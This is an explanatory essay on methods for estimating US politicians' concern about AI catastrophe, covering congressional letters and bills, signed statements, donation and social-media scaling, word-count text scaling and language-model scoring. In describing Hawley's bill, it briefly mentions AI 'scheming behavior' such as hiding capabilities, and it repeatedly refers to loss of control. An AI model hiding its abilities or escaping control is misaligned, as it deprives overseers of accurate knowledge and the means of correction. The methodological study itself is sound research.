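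Some people are missing from a list because it was meant for a different group. On May 13, 2026, 35 members of the House signed a letter about advanced AI to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The same day, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent Cairncross and four other officials his own letter about the security risks of advanced AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). Banks is a senator, so his absence from the House letter is not evidence of indifference.

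### Cheap and costly acts

The weight an analyst should give a signature depends on how much likelier a worried person is to sign than an unworried one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst starts with a 40 percent estimate that a legislator is worried about catastrophe. If 12 percent of worried legislators and 6 percent of unworried ones would sign a certain letter, a signature raises the estimate to 57 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to 38 percent. If 2 percent of worried legislators and 0.1 percent of unworried ones would sponsor a drastic bill, sponsoring it raises the estimate to 93 percent, but not sponsoring it leaves the estimate just under 40 percent. A rare act can therefore be excellent evidence about the few people who do it, while its absence is nearly useless as evidence about everyone else.

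The May letter is more like the first case. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led it, and 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats signed it. The text, published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026), is mostly about software. Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The signers asked Cairncross to plan for a surge in such discoveries and to set up a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give trusted defenders early access. They also wanted the government to watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or with AI research itself.

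A signature on this letter is good evidence that a member takes AI-assisted hacking seriously, but only weak evidence of their views on loss of control. A member who thinks talk of AI catastrophe is silly could still sign to protect a bank or a hospital in the district. One sentence begins "Regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance", which made it easier for members who disagree about the future of AI to sign together. The list of names also needs checking, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted 32 signers and a dataset built from that story would have left out three people.

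Hawley's bill would impose much more. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for federal testing. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's list of dangers includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as an AI system hiding what it can do, but also damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Hawley putting national security, civil liberties and labour protections first. Blumenthal complained of companies rushing unsafe products to market. An analyst can therefore be fairly sure that a cosponsor supports compulsory testing, but can't be sure which danger persuaded them.

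Blackburn cosponsored S 2938 in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). During the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, she had spoken about children and entertainers, so her support for a bill about loss of control is new information about her views. She was the only cosponsor among the 28 members of the committee handling the bill.

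Signing is riskier for some people than for others. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Hawley and Blackburn therefore risked annoying a president of their own party, while Blumenthal, a Democrat, did not. Other things being equal, the two Republicans' names are stronger evidence of conviction than his.

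Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and send some offenders to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, names no other member of Congress as a backer. Readers can track the bill's cosponsors under S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

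It would be odd to sponsor such a bill without believing that AI could escape human control. But Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so its sponsors had little need to worry about its effects. Axios suggested that Sanders saw an audience that wanted much more aggressive policy, in which case sponsoring the bill may have gained him support. Both points would matter more for a member who cosponsored the bill without giving a reason than they do for Sanders.

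Not backing the bill is almost no evidence of a person's views on AI risk, because the bill combines so many proposals. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Someone could want to ban machines far cleverer than people and still object to banning machines that are only as clever. A list of endorsements doesn't distinguish worried non-supporters from people who have never heard of the bill. For example, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and didn't endorse the ban.

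Sanders's earlier bill to halt data centre construction shows the same problem in an extreme form. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) lists zero cosponsors for it. The bill covers AI safety, jobs, electricity costs, pollution and labour standards, so the other 99 senators may have withheld support for reasons other than its claims about safety.

### Statements signed by opinion leaders

Three public statements help in estimating the views of people outside Congress, and each supports a different conclusion. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included leading AI scientists, the heads of several AI companies and Representative Ted Lieu. Signing is direct evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, but the sentence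 mentions no policy, so an analyst can't infer that a signer supports a pause, a licensing scheme or any other law. There is no public list of the people the organisers asked, so outsiders can't calculate how many refused.

Signers of the superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This ban is conditional, unlike the permanent one in Sanders's bill, so someone could consistently support one and reject the other. The accompanying text lists concerns ranging from job losses and lost freedoms to human extinction, and signers such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry may well have had different ones in mind. Famous people didn't need an invitation, since members of the public could also sign, but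 few busy people seek out statements to sign.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI asked parliamentarians to back a statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that the UK should introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. More than 100 had done so by December 2025. British MPs usually vote with their party, so a signature can reveal differences of opinion that don't show up in their votes. Signing is less politically risky for members of the House of Lords, who don't have to win elections. ControlAI's staff briefed many parliamentarians in person and asked for their support, so the group should know roughly who declined, and researchers could learn more from those names than from additional signatures.

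The best way to find out why people signed a letter is to ask them. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with early signers of a different letter, the March 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Many of the signers were not mainly worried about extinction, and few expected the companies to stop. Some treated the letter as a way to get people talking. An analyst who assumed that every signer believed in AI catastrophe and wanted a six-month pause would have been wrong about many of them on both counts.

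The employees of AI companies who backed the Sanders–Casar bill also gave different reasons. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Both men took some risk by publicly supporting a bill that would restrict their employers, but only their statements show that they hold different beliefs about how likely disaster is.

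### Estimating positions from donations

Donors tend to give to politicians they agree with, so a list of a politician's donors is evidence of that politician's views. *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions* (Bonica 2016) uses contributions to predict how candidates would vote, including candidates who have never held office.

The simplest version uses only weighted averages. Suppose a donor gives $3,000 to a member whose voting score is 0.4 and $1,000 to one whose score is 0.8. The donor's score is then 0.5, because three quarters of the money went to the first member. If a new candidate raises $6,000 from this donor and $2,000 from another whose score is −0.1, the candidate's score is 0.35.

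Bonica's best model is a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. He trained it on 1,718 candidates whose NOMINATE scores were known from their votes in Congress. The inputs were each candidate's party, home state and gender, along with gifts from about 64,000 donors who had each given to at least 15 of the candidates. He tested the model on candidates left out of the training. The table shows how closely several scores correlate with NOMINATE, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

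| Score based on | All candidates | Democrats only | Republicans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, random forest | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Donations, weighted averages | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Donations, older method not trained on votes | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Votes in a member's first two years | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The random forest did just as well when Bonica gave it data only on the money candidates raised before entering Congress. Donations can therefore predict a newcomer's future voting almost as well as two years of actual votes can.

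However, the 0.97 partly reflects how far apart the parties are. Guessing that every member votes with their party's majority correctly predicts 87 percent of House votes, compared with 89.4 percent for the random forest and 90 percent for NOMINATE itself. The within-party columns are a better guide for an analyst who already knows a member's party.

Even if this score predicted the roll-call scale perfectly, it would reflect only the issues that come up for a vote. Bonica shows how much the choice of issues matters by comparing two scales, one built only from the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of legislators and the other only from those of NARAL, an abortion-rights group. The Chamber is a business lobby. The two scales have a correlation of 0.70 overall, but 0.43 among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans. Business and abortion are two of the most familiar left–right issues in American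 politics, and AI has split members of the same party much less predictably.

Suppose that, within one party, general ideology correlates at 0.2 with concern about AI catastrophe. If a donation score correlates at 0.81 with ideology within that party, and its errors are unrelated to views on AI, it should correlate at only about 0.16 with that concern (0.81 × 0.2). It would then account for less than 3 percent of the variation in concern between members.

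Training the model on AI positions instead of NOMINATE scores would mostly fit it to coincidences, because there are only a few dozen known positions and tens of thousands of donors. The useful donors would be those who choose candidates because of AI, but many are new to politics and may not yet have given to enough candidates for a model to learn much from them. This could change after a few more elections.

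### Estimating positions from online ties

Pablo Barberá's 2015 model applies a similar idea to Twitter (now X). It assumes that users prefer to follow political accounts close to their own position. The probability that user i follows account j is

P(follow) = logistic(α_j + β_i − γ(θ_i − φ_j)²)

where θ_i is the user's position and φ_j the account's. The term α_j allows for the fact that some accounts are popular with everyone, and β_i for the fact that some users follow a lot of politicians. The number γ sets how much distance matters, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. If α_j + β_i is 1 and γ is 1, a user at the same point as the account follows it with a probability of 0.73. For a user two units away, the probability falls to 0.05. The software estimates all the positions together from millions of decisions to follow or not, much as it does with votes.

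Social-media scores can cover more people, because a bishop or a newspaper columnist may have no voting record and no donors but still follow hundreds of accounts. Like donation scores, they are less accurate within a party. Bonica describes a comparison by Tausanovitch and Warshaw of scores from surveys, donations and social media with scores from votes. Most of the measures sorted legislators into the right party but did less well at telling members of the same party apart. Bonica used a random forest to answer that criticism for donations, but it doesn't improve the social-media scores.

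A further problem for AI is that people follow accounts they disagree with. A senator who follows Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who now warns about it, may share his fears, may want to know what critics are planning, or may have an aide who manages the account. An analyst could fit the model to AI accounts alone, so that the line would at least be about AI. But many people who pay close attention to AI follow both the company executives and their critics, and the line might then separate engineers from campaigners, regardless of their views on catastrophe. The analyst would need to check the line against people whose views are known from their own words.

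### AI money in the 2026 elections

Money meant to influence AI policy seems like better evidence than donations in general. Leading the Future is a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by AI investors and executives. It opposes candidates it thinks would regulate AI too heavily. Anthropic has funded a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

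Super PACs cannot legally coordinate their spending with candidates, so a candidate can receive help without asking for it or wanting it. The spending mostly reflects the group's guess about where the candidate stands. Sometimes that guess adds nothing to the public record. For example, Leading the Future announced in 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, but his sponsorship of an AI safety bill was already public. The guess may be more informative for a candidate with no record on AI, because political groups often interview candidates or send them questionnaires before deciding whom to help.

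Groups also like to back winners. An AI super PAC that supports an incumbent who is certain to be re-elected may just want the incumbent to be receptive to it later. Spending in a close primary between two candidates of the same party is better evidence of a candidate's views, because the group has passed over someone with similar politics. But the group may have slightly preferred one candidate's position on data centres, which is weak evidence of whether that candidate fears losing control of AI.

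Candidates can return direct donations, so keeping one shows that the candidate doesn't mind being associated with the donor. But a technology company may give to members of a committee for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the committee's work on tax or immigration. If a member criticises AI companies, receives a donation from one and then goes quiet, the money may have changed what the member says but not what they believe. A model trained on donations would score that member as friendlier to the industry, which could correctly predict their next vote but misrepresent their beliefs.

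## Placing people on a scale by counting their words

Most members of Congress have never sponsored a bill about AI catastrophe, but many have mentioned AI in a speech, a press release or a post. Parties also control speech less strictly than votes, so Herzog and Benoit (2015) think legislators' words may be a more valid guide to their preferences. Text scaling turns those words into positions on a scale. The older methods count how often each word occurs and ignore grammar and word order. They take few resources to run, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but they need a lot of text, and most members have said little about AI.

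### Wordscores

Laver, Benoit and Garry proposed a method called Wordscores in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (2003). The analyst chooses a few anchor texts whose positions seem beyond dispute and gives each a number. The software then scores every word by how often it occurs in each anchor, and scores a new text by averaging the scores of its words.

Suppose there are two anchors, a speech by someone who fears an AI catastrophe, at +1, and a speech by someone who doesn't, at −1. The word "extinction" occurs 8 times per thousand words in the concerned speech and 2 times in the unconcerned one. A reader who came across the word, and knew only that it was from one of the two speeches, should think there was an 80 percent chance that it was the concerned one. The word's score is the average of the two positions, weighted by those chances:

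extinction: 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

"China" occurs 5 times per thousand words in the concerned speech and 15 times in the unconcerned one, so its score is

China: 0.25 × (+1) + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

A member of Congress now posts a short statement that mentions China twice and extinction once. If no other word in it appears in the anchors, the statement scores

(−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ −0.13

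If the member had said "extinction" one more time, the score would have been (−0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = +0.05, moving the member from the unconcerned half of the scale to the concerned half.

Wordscores has a standard error, which gives some warning of this. Laver and colleagues calculate it by measuring how widely the scores of a text's words scatter around their average, then dividing by the square root of the number of scored words. The three-word statement scores −0.13 with an error of 0.30, so two standard errors either side give a range of −0.73 to +0.47, from strong unconcern to moderate concern. With the extra "extinction", the range is −0.50 to +0.60. The two ranges overlap so much that the change of sign is not meaningful. A long speech with 300 scored words in the original proportions would also score −0.13, but with an error of only 0.03, so the minus sign would be fairly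 secure.

Even those ranges are probably too narrow. The formula treats each word as independent evidence, although a speaker who has said "extinction" once is likely to say it again. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes in choosing the anchors.

### Why the scores bunch together

Real statements consist mostly of words like "the" and "government", which worried and unworried people use about equally often. Such words score about 0 when the anchors are at +1 and −1. Adding 37 of them to the three-word statement would move its score from −0.13 to −0.01.

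Laver and colleagues saw this bunching when they scored a 1991 confidence debate in the Irish parliament. They placed the prime minister's speech at +1 and two opposition leaders' speeches at −1, and the other 55 speeches all scored between −0.41 and −0.25. The three assigned scores average −0.33, so neutral words pull every speech towards that number. The small differences were still informative. Ministers scored as the most supportive of the government, and the method could separate two members of the same party, Enda Kenny and Garret FitzGerald.

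The shortest speech had 625 words and a standard error of 0.020, so its uncertainty range was about half as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest speakers' scores. Many members of Congress have written nothing about AI longer than a 40-word post. If the word scores in a post of that length varied as much as those in the speech, its uncertainty range would be twice as wide as that gap.

Laver and colleagues also stretch the scores so that they spread out as widely as the anchors. This makes them easier to read, but each person's score then depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose three members have raw scores of −0.02, 0 and +0.02. With anchors at −1 and +1, stretching puts the third member at +1.41, beyond the concerned anchor. If the analyst adds a fourth member with a raw score of +0.10, the third member's score drops to −0.11, even though their words are the same. In *Validating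 Wordscores*, Bruinsma and Gemenis (2019) re-ran the original tests on British and Irish parties and found that adding or removing manifestos could change how well the results matched expert opinion. A published chart of stretched scores should therefore include the raw scores too, as Laver and colleagues recommend.

### Finding anchors for AI risk

Anchor texts need to resemble the texts they are used to score. Laver and colleagues advise against using party manifestos to score speeches, because people write and speak with different vocabularies. Anchor texts should also cover the whole scale and contain as many different words as possible.

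Speeches by Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium on state AI laws, would be a poor choice for the two ends of the scale because the two men disagree about much more than AI. "Billionaires" would probably score close to +1, so a Democrat who attacked billionaires while talking about AI and jobs would look afraid of AI catastrophe. Using a Democrat and a Republican at each end would help, since words that merely separate the parties would then score near 0. Josh Hawley, whose bill lists loss of control among its dangers, is a possible Republican for the concerned end.

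An anchor text for the unconcerned end is harder to find, because politicians who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe rarely give long speeches explaining why. They talk about innovation or beating China instead. If the analyst uses one of those speeches as the −1 anchor, the scale will run from talking about catastrophe to talking about competition, and a member who worries about both will land in the middle.

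### Wordfish

Wordfish needs no anchors. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, used it to estimate the positions of German parties from 1990 to 2005. It assumes that each word count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that happen independently at some average rate. The average rate depends on the speaker and the word:

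log(expected count) = speaker effect + word effect + word weight × position

The speaker effect accounts for some people saying more than others, and the word effect for some words being more common. The word weight plays the same role as a vote's discrimination. It is far from zero for words that people at one end of the scale use much more than people at the other, and close to zero for words like "the". Common words therefore don't pull everybody's score toward the middle the way they do in Wordscores.

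Suppose a speaker at position 0 says "extinction" twice per speech on average, and the word's weight is 0.7. In a speech of the same length, a speaker at +1 should average about four mentions (2 × e^0.7) and a speaker at −1 about one. Under a Poisson distribution with an average of four, anything from two to six mentions would be unremarkable, so the count of a single word is weak evidence of one speaker's position.

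The software estimates all these numbers together by repeatedly guessing and revising, as it does with votes. The analyst then looks at the words with large weights to work out which end of the line is which and what the line measures, which may not be AI risk. If the texts vary in several ways, a single line either combines those differences or captures only one of them. *Wordkrill* (Riesch 2025) extends the model to several dimensions, but estimating each extra dimension takes more text.

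Temple University's *use wordfish for ideological scaling* (2017) notes that the model also assumes words occur independently of each other. That is false for pairs such as "artificial" and "intelligence", and treating such words as separate evidence makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

### Opponents who use the same words

Neither method distinguishes a person who fears extinction from one who calls the fear hype. Suppose a member says, "Talk of extinction is hype, and panic about extinction only helps China." If only the words "extinction" and "China" are scored, the statement gets +0.23 on the Wordscores scale above. Another member's statement, "To prevent extinction, America must work with China, and China must work with us," gets −0.13. The scale therefore puts the sceptic on the concerned side and the worried member on the unconcerned side. Analysts also often delete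 very common words before counting, and the usual English lists of these words include "not", so "extinction is likely" and "extinction is not likely" become identical.

Laver and colleagues recognise that negation can change what a word means, but argue that in practice political opponents tend to use different words. In Britain after Margaret Thatcher, supporters of school choice said "choice", while opponents praised central planning rather than calling for "less choice". Parts of the AI debate may work this way, with one side saying "guardrails" where the other says "red tape". But it is hard to dismiss the idea of AI catastrophe without naming it, so word counts are likely to be least accurate for the belief that campaigners most want to measure.

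Scoring pairs of words could help a little by distinguishing "extinction risk" from "extinction hype". Laver and colleagues considered this but saw that a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows 4 million pairs, most of which would occur rarely or never in the anchors. A short statement would therefore have even fewer items to score.

### Topic, style and role

People's opinions have a small effect on their choice of words. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014), in *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Debate Texts on Heterogenous Topics*, rank the main influences as language, style, topic and then preference, and argue that influences higher on the list tend to obscure those below. If an analyst ran Wordfish on everything members of Congress had said about AI, the main scale would probably run from agricultural to military vocabulary, because members of the agriculture committee would talk about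 crops and drones, and members of the armed services committee about weapons and the Pentagon. Mixing press releases with social media posts could produce a scale from formal to informal English.

To reduce the problem, Lauderdale and Herzog compare people only with others who spoke in the same debate, where the topic is roughly constant. Their method, Wordshoal, first runs Wordfish separately on each debate. It then looks for a general position for each legislator that best explains where they stood in all their debates:

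position in one debate = debate's average + debate's weight × general position + noise

If legislators in a debate differed only in which part of a bill they discussed, that debate should get a weight near zero, because its pattern won't match those of the other debates.

A test on two Irish parliaments that sat between 2002 and 2011 compared each legislator's score with their membership of the governing coalition. With all of a legislator's speeches pooled, Wordfish scores had correlations of 0.16 and 0.36 with coalition membership. For Wordshoal, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.93. The uncertainty ranges from Wordfish were also implausibly narrow.

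That is a large improvement, but Wordshoal recovered the division between government and opposition rather than ideology. When the Green Party joined the coalition, its average position moved from close to the main opposition party to almost the same place as the main governing party. The Greens had probably changed their role much more than their beliefs. In the US Senate, women spoke well to the left of male colleagues from the same party and state but did not vote to the left of them. Their speeches may reflect preferences that don't show in their votes, or women and men may just speak differently. Another study of Senate votes and speeches, summarised by PoliSciData, found one dimension for ideology and another for whether a senator had a leadership role.

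Lauderdale and Herzog (2016) report that their Senate scores correlate moderately, within each party, with scores based on votes and donations. Speeches therefore carry some information about differences between members of the same party, which is what an estimate of positions on AI risk most needs. But the average two-year Senate period in their data had 7,464 speeches in 584 debates, according to the appendix to *Measuring Political Positions from Legislative Speech*, and they used only debates with at least five speakers. Congress has held far fewer debates on AI. With only three or four, members could get similar scores just because they discussed the same part of a bill, and there would be too few other debates to correct the error. The method also treats people who didn't speak as missing at random, which is doubtful where members choose whether to speak or party leaders choose for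 them.

### Words whose meaning changes

A word's score can become wrong within a year. In June 2025, "moratorium" in a speech about AI usually meant the plan to stop states enforcing their AI laws. In 2026 it could equally mean Sanders's plan to stop the construction of data centres. If the anchors came from 2025 and supporters of the 2025 plan had used the word more than its critics, a senator who backed Sanders's plan would score as friendlier to the industry each time they said it. A new term can also be missing from the anchors. "Mythos", the name of the Anthropic model that prompted a congressional letter in May 2026, would get no score if the anchors were written before the model was named.

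Budge and Pennings (2007), in *Do they work?*, tested Wordscores on several decades of British and American party platforms and called the results "not encouraging". According to Bruinsma and Gemenis, the British scores barely changed over time compared with hand-coded scores. Two of the method's inventors replied that the test was unfair because Budge and Pennings had merged several manifestos before using them as anchors. The complaint is reasonable, but an analyst of AI statements may have to do something similar, since a single year can provide too little text for good anchors.

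Frequently replacing the anchors keeps the vocabulary current but makes the scores hard to compare over time. If a member moves from −0.2 to +0.1 between two sets of anchors, the analyst can't tell how much of the change comes from the member and how much from the anchors. Rescoring the old statements with the new anchors would at least show how much the choice of anchors affects the scores.

### Tests against human judgement

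Lowe and Benoit (2013), in *Validating estimates of latent traits from textual data using human judgment*, point out that statistical models of text make many unrealistic assumptions, and they use human judgement as a benchmark for the models' scores. Most validation studies also compare scores with the opinions of experts, voters or people who have coded the texts by hand.

*Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) used two methods, Wordscores and Wordfish, to score 254 manifestos from German and Danish parties. It then measured how closely each method matched the parties' correct left–right order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On the German manifestos, which averaged about 10,300 words, both methods reached 0.7 to 0.8. On the Danish ones, which averaged about 1,200 words, Wordscores again reached 0.7 to 0.8, but Wordfish fell to between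 0.1 and 0.2.

To find out why, Hjorth and colleagues cut the German manifestos to about the Danish length by sampling words at random. This removed roughly half of Wordfish's advantage on the German texts. They attribute the other half to German parties using more ideologically charged language. They advise anyone with short, similar texts and no anchors to gather more data. Most members' statements on AI are much shorter than a Danish manifesto, and speakers on both sides use many of the same phrases about safety and American leadership.

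Wordscores did much worse when Bruinsma and Gemenis applied it to 117 parties in 23 countries, using manifestos from the 2004 European elections as anchors to score those from 2009. On the left–right scale, its agreement with experts and human coders ranged from 0.2 to 0.55, while the human measures agreed with one another at 0.75 to 0.87. The figures are lower partly because Bruinsma and Gemenis required scores to match in value as well as order, and they criticise Hjorth and colleagues for looking only at order. But Wordscores also did worse than the human measures on ordinary correlations. Some of the documents were short pamphlets, which may also have reduced agreement.

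They also used the scores to predict which group each party would join in the European Parliament. On a measure where 0 means that a party's estimated positions predict its group no better than the sizes of the groups alone, the best version of Wordscores reached 0.14. Quick judgements by students who had read the manifestos reached 0.39, and expert surveys 0.74. Counting words is attractive mainly because it saves reading, which helps little if a member's whole record on AI consists of five short statements. A person can read those in a few minutes and will usually notice sarcasm.

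Some studies, such as Egerod and Klemmensen (2020), instead compare the methods with one another, but two methods that count words can make the same mistake about a word like "extinction".

### How much the settings matter

An analyst has to make many small choices, such as which words to delete and how rare a word can be before the software ignores it. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, tested how much these choices matter by running 17 algorithms on German and American manifestos, speeches and tweets. The 5,537 attempted runs produced about 4.25 million position estimates. After allowing for factors such as country and type of text, the choice of settings accounted for less than 10 percent of the remaining variation for 13 of the 17 algorithms.

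That is only partly reassuring, because the figure counts only changes that push all parties in the same direction. It would count a new setting that moved every party half a point to the right, but not one that moved one party to the right and another equally far to the left, even though such a change would alter a map of who is worried. Parschan says that a low figure doesn't rule out such reordering. The tests also averaged the scores within each party, so they don't show whether individual politicians' scores are stable.

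For Wordfish, the settings for ignoring rare words made almost no difference to where the German parties were placed. About a fifth of its runs reversed left and right, which is easy to fix by checking a party whose position is obvious. For Wordscores, the estimated effect of the settings was zero, but the range was 0 to 0.74 because a few combinations gave very unstable results. Even a stable scale may not measure political position, since one that runs from talk of farms to talk of weapons could stay the same under every change of settings.

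Latent Semantic Scaling starts with a few seed words that the analyst chooses for each end of the scale, and scores other words by how similarly they are used. The results can depend heavily on the seeds. With just the German words for "left" and "right" as seeds, the method placed the AfD, a far-right party, on the far right. With the same texts and algorithm, a different published list of seeds placed the AfD on the far left, and two others placed nearly all the parties close to the centre. Someone measuring concern about AI would have to choose between seeds such as "extinction" and "catastrophe" and seeds such as "safety" and "guardrails", and should publish the results for both.

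### Sentences instead of words

Newer methods classify whole sentences, so they can in principle tell a warning about extinction from a joke about it. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, trained models on more than a million manifesto sentences that people had labelled as left, right or neither. Each manifesto's score is the number of right-wing sentences minus the number of left-wing ones, divided by the total number of sentences. On 147 later manifestos, the best model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from hand coding.

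The same model mislabelled over 30 percent of the left-wing and right-wing sentences, usually as neither. In a long manifesto many of these errors average out, though they leave the scores too close to zero. In a record of three sentences, one error changes the score by a third of a point on a scale from −1 to +1. An analyst of AI risk also has far fewer than a million labelled sentences to train a model on. General-purpose language models are therefore attractive, because they can score a statement without any training on the subject.

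## Scores given by language models

A general-purpose language model can read what a member of Congress has said about AI and score it, much as a human coder would. If it gets only a name, it will usually still return a score based on whatever its training data contained about that person, which may be little more than their party. The two kinds of score look the same in a published table. Roe and Amram have used language models to map views in Congress, but researchers have mostly tested the methods on older political questions, where they can check the answers against votes, experts or hand-coded texts.

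### Comparing politicians two at a time

Wu and colleagues scored US senators by giving ChatGPT-3.5 the names, parties and states of two senators at a time and asking which was more liberal or, if both were Republicans, which was more conservative. They did this three times for each of the 5,151 possible pairs among the 102 people who served in the 2019–2020 Senate. They used pairs because, when they asked for a complete ranking, ChatGPT often left senators out or gave a different list each time.

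The Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their results, turns these answers into a scale. Each senator has a score λ, and the probability that the language model picks senator i over senator j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_i − λ_j))

A senator one unit above another should win 73 percent of their comparisons, and a senator two units above should win 88 percent. The software looks for the scores that make the actual answers most likely.

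The distances on this scale come from inconsistent answers. If ChatGPT had ranked the senators the same way every time, its answers would have shown their order but not how far apart they were. Two senators end up close together when the answers about them conflict, either because their politics are similar or because the training data contained little about them. If the answers about an obscure Republican reflect the party label and are otherwise random, that senator will be rated more conservative than every Democrat and about half of the Republicans, and so will look like a typical member of the party.

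The scores correlated with NOMINATE, the standard scale based on votes, at 0.967 across the whole Senate, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Repeat runs correlated at 0.997 or more, so random variation in the answers can't explain the weaker match among Republicans. Chuck Grassley of Iowa was the 48th most conservative senator by his votes but 8th by ChatGPT's answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect senators' public support for Donald Trump and his nominees.

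The scores partly measure reputation. Even after accounting for votes and donations, they were closely related to how political activists saw the senators. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) used the same method to place US federal agencies, and explicitly asked the model which of two agencies "is perceived to be more liberal".

A test on a single issue is more relevant to AI, and Wu and colleagues ran one by asking the model which senator was more likely to support gun control. Among Republicans, the resulting scores explained 21 percent of the variation in grades from the National Rifle Association, while NOMINATE explained almost none. The scores also helped predict which Republicans would vote for a gun-safety law in 2022. The model can't have memorised that result, because the vote took place after its training data ended. But American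 politicians have talked about guns for decades, and a model has far less, or possibly nothing, to draw on for a senator's views on AI catastrophe.

### Scoring statements and averaging

*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) scores texts instead of people. Le Mens and Gallego show a model one tweet at a time, without saying who wrote it, and ask where the tweet stands from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The model can answer "NA" if the tweet isn't political. A politician's score is the average over their tweets, leaving out the NAs.

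To check the scores, Le Mens and Gallego had about 20 Americans rate each of 899 tweets by members of Congress, all posted after the original GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 scored 614 of the tweets, and its scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.90 overall, 0.69 among Democrats' tweets and 0.68 among Republicans'. Its scores predicted one person's rating about as well as the average rating from five other people did. Scoring the tweets with GPT-4 cost about $1.50, compared with £1,626 for the human raters.

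Le Mens and Gallego scored each senator by averaging the scores of 100 tweets, and the best models' results correlated with votes at above 0.9. Averaging reduces random error but not bias. If the score of one tweet is typically off by 20 points in a random direction, the average of 100 tweets will be off by about 2. With only three statements about AI, the average will be off by about 12, which is enough to move someone from fairly unconcerned to neutral.

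Splitting a text into sentences before scoring it helps in some cases but not others. When Le Mens and Gallego submitted British party manifestos whole, the scores distinguished less well between manifestos of the same party than when they submitted one sentence at a time. But submitting a senator's 100 tweets together did no significant harm. Statements about AI often need their context, since "we cannot let that happen" might refer to extinction, job losses or a Chinese lead. An analyst could score a few dozen passages both ways and see which scores agree better with those of human readers. Le Mens and Gallego insist on checking the method afresh for each new subject, and AI risk is a less familiar subject than the left–right ideology they tested.

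### Treating the models as a panel

Expert surveys ask several specialists to score a party because any one of them may be wrong. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) uses several language models for the same reason. Nine models scored 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 questions, using a scale from −10 to +10. Each model saw a written definition of the question but not the other models' answers. The published score is essentially the median. If the scores are widely spread, Gara publishes a range instead. If a question doesn't apply to a party, Gara leaves the cell blank, because a zero would wrongly count the party as moderate.

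The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Gara warns that this shows only that the scores are reproducible. The models were trained on overlapping data and may make the same mistakes, and human coders haven't yet checked the scores.

Disagreements between models can be more useful than their average score. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham is the armed group that overthrew Syria's government and then replaced it. When asked whether the group was for or against the existing regime, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered +7 or +8. The models cited the same facts in their written reasons, but those that gave low scores compared the group with the old regime and the others with the new one. A question about whether a member supports AI regulation could split a panel in the same way if the member backs a bill that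 creates weak national rules and cancels stronger state ones. A more specific question might resolve the disagreement, which adding more models wouldn't do.

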